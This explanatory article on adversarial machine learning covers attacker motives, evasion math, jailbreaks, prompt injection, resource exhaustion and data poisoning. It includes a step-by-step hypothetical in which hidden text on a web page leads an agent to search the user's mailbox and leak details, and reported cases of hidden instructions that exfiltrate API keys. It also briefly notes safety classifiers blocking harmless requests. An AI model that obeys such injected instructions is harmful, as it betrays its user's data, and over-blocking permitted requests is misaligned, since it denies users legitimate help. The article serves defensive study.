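# Attacks on AI Systems: The Growth of the Research and the Motives of Attackers

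## What is an attack on an AI system, and how does a motive differ from a method?

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make the system do something that its owner or users do not want, or to extract something from it that they mean to keep private. In one demonstration, researchers altered a photograph of a school bus with noise too faint for a person to notice, and an image classifier labelled the result an ostrich. Other attacks need no mathematics, as when a user persuades a chatbot to answer a request that its maker trained it to refuse, or a website owner hides a sentence in a page in the hope that an AI will read it and follow it as an instruction. Researchers call the study of such attacks, and of defences against them, adversarial machine learning.

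*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, excludes mistakes a model makes without an attacker's interference. It also excludes ordinary computer intrusions, such as breaking into a company's servers, even if those servers run AI. The boundary with ordinary intrusion is blurry, however. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) points out that someone who already has access to the computers can often disrupt the AI more easily than someone using mathematical tricks. Intruders traditionally wanted entry, wider privileges and data to steal. Where an AI is part of the system, they may instead want to slow it down or make it flood its operators with false alarms, so the effect on the AI is a better guide to whether it was attacked than how the intruder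 got in.

Attacking an AI is also different from using one to attack someone else. A fraudster who has a chatbot write a phishing email has attacked the person who receives it. The fraudster has attacked the chatbot too only if they had to get around a restriction first.

### Models, training and use

A model is a mathematical function *f* that turns an input *x*, such as an email, into an output *f*(*x*), such as the label "spam". Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers *θ*, called its parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. In the simplest case, developers supply examples that pair an input *x* with the right answer *y*, and an algorithm adjusts *θ* to make the average error between *f*(*x*) and *y* as small as it can. Developers then deploy the model, which means they use it on new inputs, usually with *θ* fixed.

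Most attacks in the field fit somewhere in that description. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training pairs, which changes *θ* and with it the model's later behaviour. Someone who can reach only the finished model may look for an *x* for which it produces a wrong output (evasion). Or they may send it many inputs and use the outputs to copy the model's abilities or parameters (model extraction) or to find out whether a given record was among the training examples (membership inference).

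Predictive models, such as spam filters, sort or score things, while generative models produce new text, images or sound. A large language model is a generative model that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers train it first on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, then on smaller collections of good answers and of human judgements about which of two answers is better. In this later round they try to curb harmful output, and attackers can try to undo the result.

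A company that builds a product on a language model typically puts its own instructions, called the system prompt, before whatever the user types. Its software may also add documents or web pages it fetches. The model receives all of this text without separate channels for instructions and data. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separation. They compare it with the decades-old flaw behind SQL injection, in which a website passes a visitor's text to a database, which runs it as a command.

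An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser, an email account, or a terminal for running code. The surrounding software prompts the model, works out from its reply which tool to use, uses it, and puts the result into the next prompt. These steps repeat until the task is done. A sentence that a stranger has put on a web page can spoil a chatbot's summary, and the same weakness can lead an agent to delete a file or leak a password.

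### What an attacker wants, knows and can do

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it, so a threat model describes the attacker. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists the usual three parts of this description as the attacker's knowledge, capabilities and goals. A goal here is the effect that the attack is meant to have on the AI system.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's design and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most send queries and see the answers. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues say that the main reason to study white-box attacks is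 to test a system against the worst possible adversary, and they call black-box attacks the most practical. But anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and an attack developed on such a model sometimes works on a closed one.

Capability is what the attacker can touch. For generative systems Vassilev and colleagues list four kinds:

- control of some of the training data;
- query access, meaning the ability to send the model inputs;
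- control of resources, such as web pages or documents, that the model will read while it is running;
- control of the model's own parameters.

The list of attacker capabilities is longer for predictive systems and includes control over the labels on training examples and over the source code. Capability differs from knowledge, since a person may know every weight in a model and still be unable to alter the copy that a company runs.

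Some attacks require the attacker to control much more than others. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. To plant and use one, an attacker usually has to control both some of the training data and the later input that carries the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues know of no other attack on predictive models that needs both. Indirect prompt injection requires much less, because the attacker only has to place instructions in content that a language model reads, such as a web page.

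### The four classes of objective

The 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy sorts attackers' objectives by the property of the system that the attacker wants to violate.

An attack on **availability** keeps other people or programs from getting "timely and consistent access" to a system's functions. The attacker may poison the training data until the model is useless, or feed the model inputs that use up computing time.

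In an attack on **integrity**, the system keeps running, but the attacker wants to "force it to misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that suits the attacker. The ostrich example is an integrity attack, as is using instructions on a web page to make a chatbot recommend a fraudulent shop.

A **privacy** compromise gives the attacker restricted or proprietary information. "Privacy" here has a broader meaning than in everyday speech, covering a company's secret model weights as well as the personal records in a training set. In conventional computer security, the term is "confidentiality".

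NIST adds one class for generative systems, **misuse enablement**. Vassilev and colleagues define it as an attacker's attempt to get around the technical limits that a system's owner has placed on how people may use it. The standard case is a jailbreak, which is user input that gets a model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse. The definition does not cover what the user does with the answer, since the same techniques tend to work whatever the forbidden subject.

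The older part of this scheme predates chatbots. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey by Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, already included integrity, availability and privacy, and it added two distinctions that are still useful. The first is whether the attacker is after particular samples or users, or will take any. The second is whether the attacker needs a particular mistake, such as a stop sign being read as a speed-limit sign, or will accept any mistake. Writers have used "targeted" for the first option in both distinctions, which regularly causes confusion.

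An objective is also different from a method. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, complain that the NIST taxonomy lists identical attacks more than once under different objectives, and that model poisoning alone has three identification numbers. They instead sort attacks by technique into eleven types, which is probably handier for an engineer who wants a checklist. But the repetition in the NIST taxonomy reflects the fact that one technique can serve several goals, as Vassilev and colleagues explain. Indirect prompt injection, for example, can stop a system working, distort its answers or leak its user's data, so knowing the method isn't enough to identify the objective.

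### One hidden sentence, three motives

Knowing the objective also doesn't establish the motive, the reason a person wants that effect. For example, a web page may contain a sentence, invisible to human visitors, that tells any AI reading the page to drop its instructions and print random numbers. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for embedded instructions to AI systems, added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, and confirmed 15,387 cases. The most common wording was the demand for random numbers, with 3,504 copies on 373 hosts (roughly, websites).

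Suppose three people put this sentence on their sites. One is a student who thinks it would be funny to see a chatbot babble. Another is a novelist who is angry that AI companies copy her chapters for training data without asking, and she means the numbers as a protest. The last is a shopkeeper. He knows that a competitor's AI agent reads his prices every night, and he wants to fill the competitor's price table with rubbish.

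All three attackers want to make the model's output useless, an objective that fits most naturally under attacks on availability in the NIST scheme. None of them needs to know anything about the model, and they all have the same capability, control of a page that it reads. Their threat models are therefore identical.

Someone who only wants to filter out the sentence does not need to know the motive, but the motive helps predict what the attacker will do next. The student will probably get bored. The novelist might take the sentence down if the companies asked permission or paid. The shopkeeper has a reason to reword it every time the competitor's filter catches it, and no apology or licence fee will change his mind.

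Much of the technical literature treats motive and objective as the same thing. *Attacks, Defenses, And Tools* (2022), a framework for describing attacks, has a single entry for the attacker's "goal and motivation", but it lists only objectives there, namely violations of integrity, availability and privacy. Katy Warr did try to classify motives in *Attack Motivations*, a chapter of her O'Reilly book *Strengthening Deep Neural Networks* (2019), where she proposed evasion, influence and confusion. Influence, which she defined as affecting automated decisions for some kind of gain, is close to a motive. Evasion is not, because her examples range from getting round web filters to camouflage against surveillance, and the people who do these things may share little beyond the technique.

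### How to infer a motive

Investigators usually get a piece of text or a log of queries, with no explanation and often no name, so they have to infer the attacker's motive from clues.

The wording of a prompt is the most obvious clue to the attacker's motive, especially when it names someone who stands to gain. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 hidden instructions that promoted a job candidate, and the motive for those is easy to guess. An instruction involving random numbers has no obvious beneficiary. The team grouped prompts by similarity of meaning, and two of the researchers then labelled each group by its apparent aim and the kind of AI it seemed to address. They put 2,632 of the 15,387 cases, about one in six, in a category for prompts whose further purpose they could not determine. A case could have more than one label, so the six main categories add up to 20,249.

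The placement of the instructions also gives evidence of motive. More than half of them, 7,887, were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends along with a page and that visitors cannot normally edit. This suggests that the site's operator, rather than a passing vandal, added them. Most of the prompts also seemed to address crawlers and data scrapers, and Khodayari and colleagues interpreted the pattern as a conflict between site owners and automated collection. Yet they classified instructions to produce garbage as "offensive" and explicit bans on reuse as "defensive". The angry novelist's instructions would therefore count as offensive even though her motive is defensive, because a label based on the text captures only her objective, which is disruption.

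Thomas Brunner, Yu-Han Liu and Moni Pande of Google ran into a related difficulty in April 2026. They searched a public archive of web pages for the same kind of hidden instruction, had Google's Gemini model classify the intent of each suspicious passage, and checked the results by hand. Their categories included harmless pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, promotion of a business, deterrence of AI agents, theft of data and destruction. This list mixes motives, such as pranks, with objectives, such as theft of data, and a single instruction can easily have both. One prank, quoted in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, told the AI to "Tweet like a bird". Other sites carried commands to delete every file on the user's machine, and the Google team thought that these too came mostly from individuals who were experimenting or joking. They may well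 be right, but they relied on how crude the commands were, and an unskilled saboteur would also write crude commands.

Asking the attackers is better where possible. Interviews can reveal reasons that no text shows, but only from people willing to talk, who may describe their own conduct too favorably. Court records can contain private messages, payment records and sworn testimony, which are about the best evidence of motive available. But they cover only people who were caught and taken to court, so they probably over-represent attacks that involve a victim and money.

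People attack AI systems for seven broad reasons. The attacker and objective beside each reason are the most likely ones, but others are possible.

| Motive | Typical attacker | Typical objective |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity or fun | Hobbyist, student, independent researcher | Misuse enablement, often a jailbreak for its own sake |
| Embarrassing a company | Critic, journalist, annoyed customer | Integrity violation or misuse enablement that yields a quotable blunder |
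| Gain from skewed output | Seller, job applicant, propagandist | Integrity violation: a favourable answer or ranking |
| Money through crime | Fraudster, data thief | Privacy compromise, or an integrity violation that makes an agent act for the thief |
| Espionage | State agency, rival developer | Privacy compromise: confidential data or a copy of the model |
| Sabotage | Hostile state, competitor, resentful insider | Availability breakdown or integrity violation |
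| Protecting one's own work or privacy | Artist, website owner, person avoiding surveillance | Availability breakdown for scrapers, or an integrity violation in models that use the material |

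## How do attacks on a running system work?

An attacker often cannot change a model's training data or its parameters *θ*, and can only choose the finished model's inputs. Without changing *θ*, those inputs can make a classifier mislabel an image (evasion), get a chatbot to answer a request it would otherwise refuse (a jailbreak), give an agent instructions that its user never gave (prompt injection) or increase the owner's computing bill (resource exhaustion).

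### Evasion: why tiny changes add up

The simplest classifier computes a linear score. It multiplies each input *x*ᵢ, such as the brightness of one pixel, by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results:

*w*·*x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Say that a score above zero means "school bus" and a score below zero means "something else". An attacker wants to push a bus photograph below zero, but may change each input by at most *ε*, an amount too small for a person to notice. The best plan is to lower every input that has a positive weight by *ε* and raise every input that has a negative weight by *ε*. Each change takes *ε*|*w*ᵢ| off the score, and none of them cancels another, so the total shift is

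*ε*(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|).

With 1,000 inputs, an average |*w*ᵢ| of 0.02 and an *ε* of 0.05, the absolute weights add up to 20, so the score falls by 0.05 × 20 = 1.0. Each input contributes only about a thousandth of that drop, but together they lower a photograph's score from 0.8 to −0.2, which changes its label.

Random noise of the same strength would barely change the score, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel. If every weight has a size of 0.02, random changes of ±0.05 typically move the score by about 0.03. A classifier can therefore do well on grainy photographs and still fail on an altered one that looks clean.

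Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) generalise the argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If each of *n* inputs changes by *ε* and the average weight has size *m*, the score shifts by *εmn*, which grows with *n* even if *ε* stays fixed. A colour photograph 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 inputs. If the average weight were still 0.02, a change of about 0.0003 per input would move the score by 1.0. An 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the smallest change the file can record is more than ten times what the attacker needs.

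### From linear scores to deep networks

A deep network has no single list of weights to read off, but calculus supplies a substitute. Let *J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) be the network's error on input *x* when the right answer is *y*. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* is a list of numbers, one per input, showing how fast the error grows as that input increases. For a small change *η*, the error is roughly

*J*(*θ*, *x* + *η*, *y*) ≈ *J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) + *η*·∇ₓ*J*.

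This is a linear score again, with the gradient in place of the weights, so the same plan works. The attacker adds

*η* = *ε* sign(∇ₓ*J*),

which means plus *ε* where the gradient is positive and minus *ε* where it is negative. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It is fast because training already relies on the same calculation: a developer finds how the error depends on *θ* and moves *θ* to reduce it, while the attacker finds how the error depends on *x* and moves *x* to increase it. Taking only the sign uses up the full allowance at every input, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. The attacker then clips any value that has left the range the image format permits.

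With *ε* set to a quarter of the range from black to white, the method raised one network's error rate on handwritten digits to 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. People can see a change of that size, but they can still read the digits. Goodfellow and colleagues needed a far smaller change for photographs. An *ε* of 0.007 was enough to make GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, classify a panda as a gibbon.

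They concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Later evidence has weakened that explanation. Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and apply an exactly linear formula within each, so researchers can check whether an image and its altered copy share a region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they do not, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The linear argument is exact for linear models but only a first approximation for deep ones. The method still works because a gradient can point in the right direction even if the slope changes further along. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

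### Evasion with less access

Computing a gradient requires the model's parameters. An attacker who can only send queries has to estimate the gradient, and how hard this is depends on what the system returns. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes black-box systems that return scores from those that return only a final answer.

If the system returns scores, the attacker can slightly change one input value at a time and see how much the score moves. Each estimate takes about 1,000 queries for 1,000 values. A photograph takes over 150,000, so attackers save queries by changing random groups of pixels together. If the system returns only labels, the attacker can start with a picture that already gets the label they want and blend it step by step towards the original for as long as the label holds. Both approaches produce long runs of nearly identical queries,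 which an operator can look for and cut off.

An attacker can avoid most of the queries through transfer, which means training or downloading a similar model, computing the altered input on that model, and then trying it on the target. This works surprisingly often. Goodfellow and colleagues think this is because models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, even when their designs differ. Usually, though, only some of the altered inputs transfer. In one of their tests, inputs built on one network fooled a more robust version of it 19.6% of the time, while inputs built on the more robust version fooled the original 40.9% of the time.

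A camera makes things harder, because the attacker cannot set individual pixels. Distance, angle and light change with every frame, and a printer may not reproduce the right colours. Attackers usually answer this by changing a small area as much as they like, instead of changing the whole image slightly. They design a patch *δ* to maximise the average error over many simulated viewing conditions *t*:

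maximise over *δ* the average over *t* of *J*(*θ*, *t*(*x*, *δ*), *y*).

Here *t*(*x*, *δ*) is the scene with the patch in it, as it would appear to the camera after a given change in rotation, size or lighting. The result is often a garish sticker that is easy to see, though few people would recognise it as an attack. Clothing is harder to design because fabric folds as the wearer moves, so the designer has to simulate the folds too. Some people wear such patterns to protect their privacy.

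The most familiar defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate altered inputs during training and teach the model the right answers for them. In the digit experiments it cut the error rate on fast-gradient examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. That is still far from safe, particularly since the retrained network remained very confident when it was wrong. Many other defences have fared worse. Nasr and colleagues say that variants of known, simple attacks regularly break defences published at the top conferences.

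### Jailbreaks: why a trained refusal can fail

Unlike an evasion attack, which causes a model to make a mistake, a jailbreak causes it to do something it is able to do but has been trained to refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why this training fails.

They called the first "competing objectives". Developers train a language model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and decline harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a request that makes them conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way. Because the model has been rewarded for helpfulness over a huge range of conversations, it sometimes complies.

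The other reason is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from a huge and varied body of text, while its safety training uses a much smaller set of examples. The model can therefore understand requests in forms that the safety training hardly covered. It answers these requests because their unusual form doesn't trigger the refusal it learned from ordinary ones.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea by building attacks based on it. The attacks targeted GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of early 2023, and succeeded on over 96% of the test requests, including all 32 from the makers' own red teaming. Any on-topic answer counted as a success, accurate or not. Their control tests are better evidence for the explanation. When they kept an attack's structure but reversed the instructions meant to create the conflict, the model went back to refusing.

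*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes how jailbreak methods progressed from prompts written by hand, to automated searches that use the model's internals, to a second language model that writes a prompt, reads the reply and revises. The automated search descends directly from the fast gradient sign method, but it is poorly suited to text because a word can't be changed slightly, as a pixel's brightness can. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to tune a string of just 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). The resulting string is easy to spot because it usually looks like gibberish. Skilled people using trial and error still beat most automated methods.

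Wei and colleagues argued that making models bigger would not solve either problem, and that safety mechanisms would have to become as sophisticated as the models. Developers have since gone some way in that direction by training models against automated attackers and adding classifiers, separate models that look for dangerous content. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three models from the AI company Anthropic with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. All three models resisted most attacks. Disguising a request in a fixed way had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attackers that adapted to the model's replies.

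That looks like progress against mismatched generalisation, at least for the disguises that developers know about. But *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that techniques a model can withstand one at a time may succeed when combined, because the combination falls outside what safety training covered. There are too many combinations for any developer to train on all of them.

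The companies' own tests show similar results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even against attackers not used in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that testers found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It also acknowledges that the classifiers will still block some harmless requests, because Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity. Such strictness inconveniences ordinary users, and a company can always make its product harder to jailbreak by making it less useful.

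### Prompt injection: instructions that arrive as data

In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's maker. Prompt injection targets the instructions that a particular application or user has given. In the direct form, the attack comes from the user, as when a customer types a message meant to override a shop's instruction to the model to discuss only orders. This form overlaps with jailbreaking, and *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classifies both as adversarial prompt attacks. In the indirect form, a third party plants instructions for the model, and the user is the victim.

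Both forms work because instructions and data reach the model in one sequence of tokens. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports security researcher Ariel Fogel's view that no reliable mechanism enforces different levels of privilege within that sequence. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the system prompt more weight than a web page. But the model has only learned a tendency to respect the markers. The software doesn't enforce them the way an operating system keeps a program out of another user's files.

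Programmers largely fixed SQL injection by sending the database its command and the visitor's text separately. This fix is hard to apply to language models because people want them to act on what they read. If a user asks an agent to "do what Anna asks in her email", the agent has to follow instructions in the email, but only Anna's, and only those the user would approve of. Whether a sentence is an instruction or data depends on what the user meant, so no marker can settle it in advance.

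A mistake here does much more harm when the model has tools, because an agent acts with permissions the user has already granted. According to Anthropic's card, the attacker does not need to pick a victim, since one email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises those inboxes.

### One attack, from web page to action

Imagine a traveller who asks an agent to compare three hotels. The agent can browse the web and search the traveller's email.

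1. The attacker runs a hotel review site and adds a paragraph in the same colour as the background. It addresses AI assistants, and presents a search of the visitor's mailbox as a step needed to see the prices.
2. The model, working on the comparison, asks to open the page. The surrounding software fetches it, discards the layout and puts the text into the next prompt. The colour that hid the paragraph from people has now gone.
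3. The model predicts what should come next. If it treats the paragraph as part of the job, its reply is a request to search the mailbox.
4. The software checks whether the agent may use the mailbox. It may, because the traveller connected it last month, so the search runs under the traveller's own login.
5. The results go into the prompt, and the model asks to open another address on the attacker's site, this time with details from the emails written into the address. Requesting the page delivers the details to the attacker.
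6. The agent finishes the comparison and recommends a hotel.

Every component did what its programmers built it to do, and the traveller sees only a hotel recommendation. The attacker did not steal a password or exploit a bug in the usual sense.

Researchers have demonstrated each part of this chain. *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) describes an attack by the researcher Michael Bargury that began with a document shared to the victim's Google Drive. The document contained 300 words of instructions in white, size-one type. When the victim asked ChatGPT to summarise a meeting, the hidden text described the request as a mistake and instructed ChatGPT to search the Drive for API keys, the passwords that programs use with one another. It also instructed ChatGPT to add the keys to the address of an image. Loading the image sent the keys to an outside server.

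Some attacks are even harder for the user to notice. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an agent for urgent emails. A fake marketing message gets the agent to mark a notice about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline. The study used data from a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final message gave no sign of it. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, roughly 3%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers would usually have to guess, so Dziemian and colleagues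 treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

### How well the defences against injection hold

The simplest defence is to add text to the prompt. A developer can mark which parts to trust, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model has just read it when it responds. Nasr and colleagues found that these two defences let through as few as 1% of attacks from a standard set of old ones. When they used an automated search that adjusted its attacks to the defence, over 95% got through. They broke 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections in this way, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of the 12. Nasr and colleagues gave themselves plenty of computing power, as is conventional in security research, so their results show that the defences can be beaten but give little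 indication of what beating them would cost a criminal.

Training the model to ignore injected instructions works better, but the choice of training attacks matters a good deal. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports an experiment in which researchers retrained copies of a small model on the successful attacks from two automated tools. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The model trained on the larger set was more vulnerable. At worst, new attacks hijacked it in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, against 11 of 40 for the other. The numbers are small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers' explanation is that the more productive tool kept rewording a few tricks. When they rewarded variety of technique instead, fixed attacks on a public test succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, though attackers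 who could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the hard tasks.

Companies also put checks around the model. Anthropic uses what it calls probes to inspect incoming material for likely injections, and in some products a classifier also blocks dangerous actions before they run, so an attacker would have to get past both. The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results with and without these protections. An automated attacker had 200 tries at each scenario in the coding and computer-use tests, and 10 in the browser tests.

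| Setting | Successful attempts, no injection safeguards | With safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 and 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 and 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 and 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | 2.64% | 0% | 10 and 0 of 110 |

The browser result is excellent, but those attacks were written against an older model and did not adapt. The coding result is more sobering because the stronger attacker broke nearly all 40 scenarios even with the safeguards on. It had practised on the same scenarios, which Anthropic considers unrealistically generous to the attacker.

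When a separate filter flags a request as a possible cybersecurity risk, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the stronger attacker and no injection safeguards, about 64% of requests went to the older model, and every successful attack came through it. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This does not prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, since the filter may have diverted the most dangerous requests. But it suggests that a safeguard against one kind of misuse can expose users to a different attack.

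A set of about 1,800 attacks, collected from competitions by the security firm Gray Swan, allows comparisons between companies. Given 15 attempts at a scenario, an attacker succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. OpenAI reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies tested with somewhat different safeguards, so small differences in their results mean little. Averages over a broader range of models are worse. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that tested models as old as Claude 3 Haiku, found that about a fifth of attacked runs ended in a compromise.

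Attackers benefit from repeated attempts. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that, in one setting without safeguards, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 15 would have been enough to pass 90%. Evidently, attacks almost never succeed in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others. A low average success rate is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker who finds one attack that works can send it to everybody.

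Since no filter or training method stops every injection, some designers limit what a hijacked agent could do. The programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The traveller's agent had all three. A rule from Meta allows an agent at most two of them in a session unless a person approves its actions. Poireault reports that Fogel told a security conference that such rules limit the damage but are not a complete defence, because attacks already exist that need only two of the properties. Lists of pre-approved commands can also backfire if they include the command the attacker wants.

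Schneier wrote in August 2025 that no agent was secure against these attacks. Their measured success rates have fallen a lot since then, but his statement still holds if "secure" is meant as it is for encryption. In a statement quoted by ITPro, OpenAI called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it with scams. The comparison seems fair, because banks manage fraud by making it rarer and capping the losses, and an attacker similarly gains less from an agent with a spending limit and no access to the mailbox.

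### Resource exhaustion: making a model work too hard

Some attackers want the model to take a long time to answer and do not care what it says. Liao and colleagues list denial of service among the severe consequences of attacks on language models. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through the network. It stops when it produces a marker that ends the answer or reaches a limit that the operator has set. The attacker needs to send only one short message, but the operator's cost grows with the length of the reply. If an ordinary answer takes 500 tokens and an attacker's question draws out 50,000, that question costs the operator at least as much as 100 ordinary ones.

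Attackers can more easily waste computation on models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because a problem that seems to need a lot of thought can produce long reasoning even when the final answer is a single word. An attacker can also put the problem on a web page, so that an agent that reads the page spends its user's time and money on it.

Agents can also get stuck in loops. A site might offer an endless series of pages, with the missing information always appearing to be on the next one. The software adds every result to the prompt, so each round costs more than the last. If each round adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads everything each time, it reads about 5 million tokens over 100 rounds, although the pages contain only 100,000. Storing earlier calculations for reuse lowers the cost but does not end the loop.

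Attackers can also slow down image systems. Many object detectors propose candidate boxes and then compare them in pairs to remove duplicates. An image that produces 100 candidates requires up to 4,950 comparisons. If an attacker alters the image to produce 10,000 candidates, the detector has to make up to 50 million. A delay of a second or two matters much more in a car than in a photo album.

Operators can defend against these attacks without understanding them, because tokens, seconds and money are easy to count. They cap the length of a reply, the number of rounds and the amount one user can spend. No general test can determine in advance whether a process will ever finish, so a cap is usually the only sure way to stop one that won't. Setting the cap is difficult because customers now give agents software jobs that run for hours, and a limit low enough to stop every attacker would also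 cut off some paying customers.

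## How do attacks on training data, or on a model's secrets, work?

Poisoning alters a model's behaviour, and the damage lasts after the attacker has gone. Model extraction and membership inference target what the model's owner keeps private, without changing the model.

### Poisoning a simple detector

Suppose a company reduces each of 1,000 normal records of network traffic to a single number. The mean is 0, the standard deviation is 1, and a detector flags any new record that lies more than 3 from the mean. An attacker's own traffic scores 3.4, so the detector would catch it. But if the attacker first slips 50 records with a score of 10 into the training data, the mean moves to

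(1,000 × 0 + 50 × 10) / 1,050 ≈ 0.48.

The attacker's traffic now lies 2.92 from the mean and passes. Honest traffic with a score of −2.6 now lies 3.08 away and sets off a false alarm.

In general, adding *m* records at distance *d* from the mean of *n* normal records moves the mean by *md*/(*n* + *m*). Against a million normal records, the same 50 would move it by only 0.0005, and the attacker would need 50,000 to get the original effect. At a given distance, the effect depends on the poison's share of the data, because every normal record pulls the mean back.

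A detector built on the median would resist this attack better. If the normal scores follow a bell curve, the 50 extra records move the median by about 0.06, however extreme they are. The company could also discard outliers before training, but an attacker can add records that score 2.9, wait for the mean to drift, and then add records with slightly higher scores.

That slow approach works only on systems that keep learning. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of detectors in industrial plants, which operators retrain because normal readings change over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining can make a later attack look normal.

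### General damage, chosen targets and hidden triggers

Some attackers poison training data to make the whole model worse. In a 2008 attack on spam filters, researchers put long runs of words from legitimate emails into spam. A filter trained on those messages treated ordinary words as signs of spam and began to block real mail. Developers can usually spot such damage because accuracy falls on their routine tests.

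Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how this kind of damage grows in language models. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether a share *ε* of the training text was corrupted, then compared their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on clean text:

Δ(*ε*) = *P*(poisoned) / *P*(clean) − 1 ≈ *Cε*ᵃ.

If the model's error responds smoothly to the poison, the exponent *a* should be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues suspect that rare examples are responsible, because a model has to respond strongly to them to learn from them, which also makes it respond strongly to poison. In their simplified mathematical model, this pushes *a* below 2, so small amounts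 of poison do more harm than the smooth theory predicts. They hypothesize that the same happens in real language models.

Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer in one or a few cases and leaves the rest alone. An attacker who controls the labels can add several near-copies of a malicious file to the training data and label them safe. Often the attacker can't choose the labels, because the makers of malware detectors take them from antivirus software. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes an attack that works without control of the labels, by exploiting files on which the antivirus software and the detector disagree. The paper reports that the poisoned files are valid programs and look much like normal ones to the detector, so standard filters have trouble finding them.

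A backdoor attack adds a trigger to the training data. In 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed those images' labels. The classifier learned to give the new label to any image that contained the patch. Later experiments on face recognition used sunglasses and earrings as triggers. Ordinary tests do not reveal a backdoor, because they do not contain its trigger.

### The 250-document experiment

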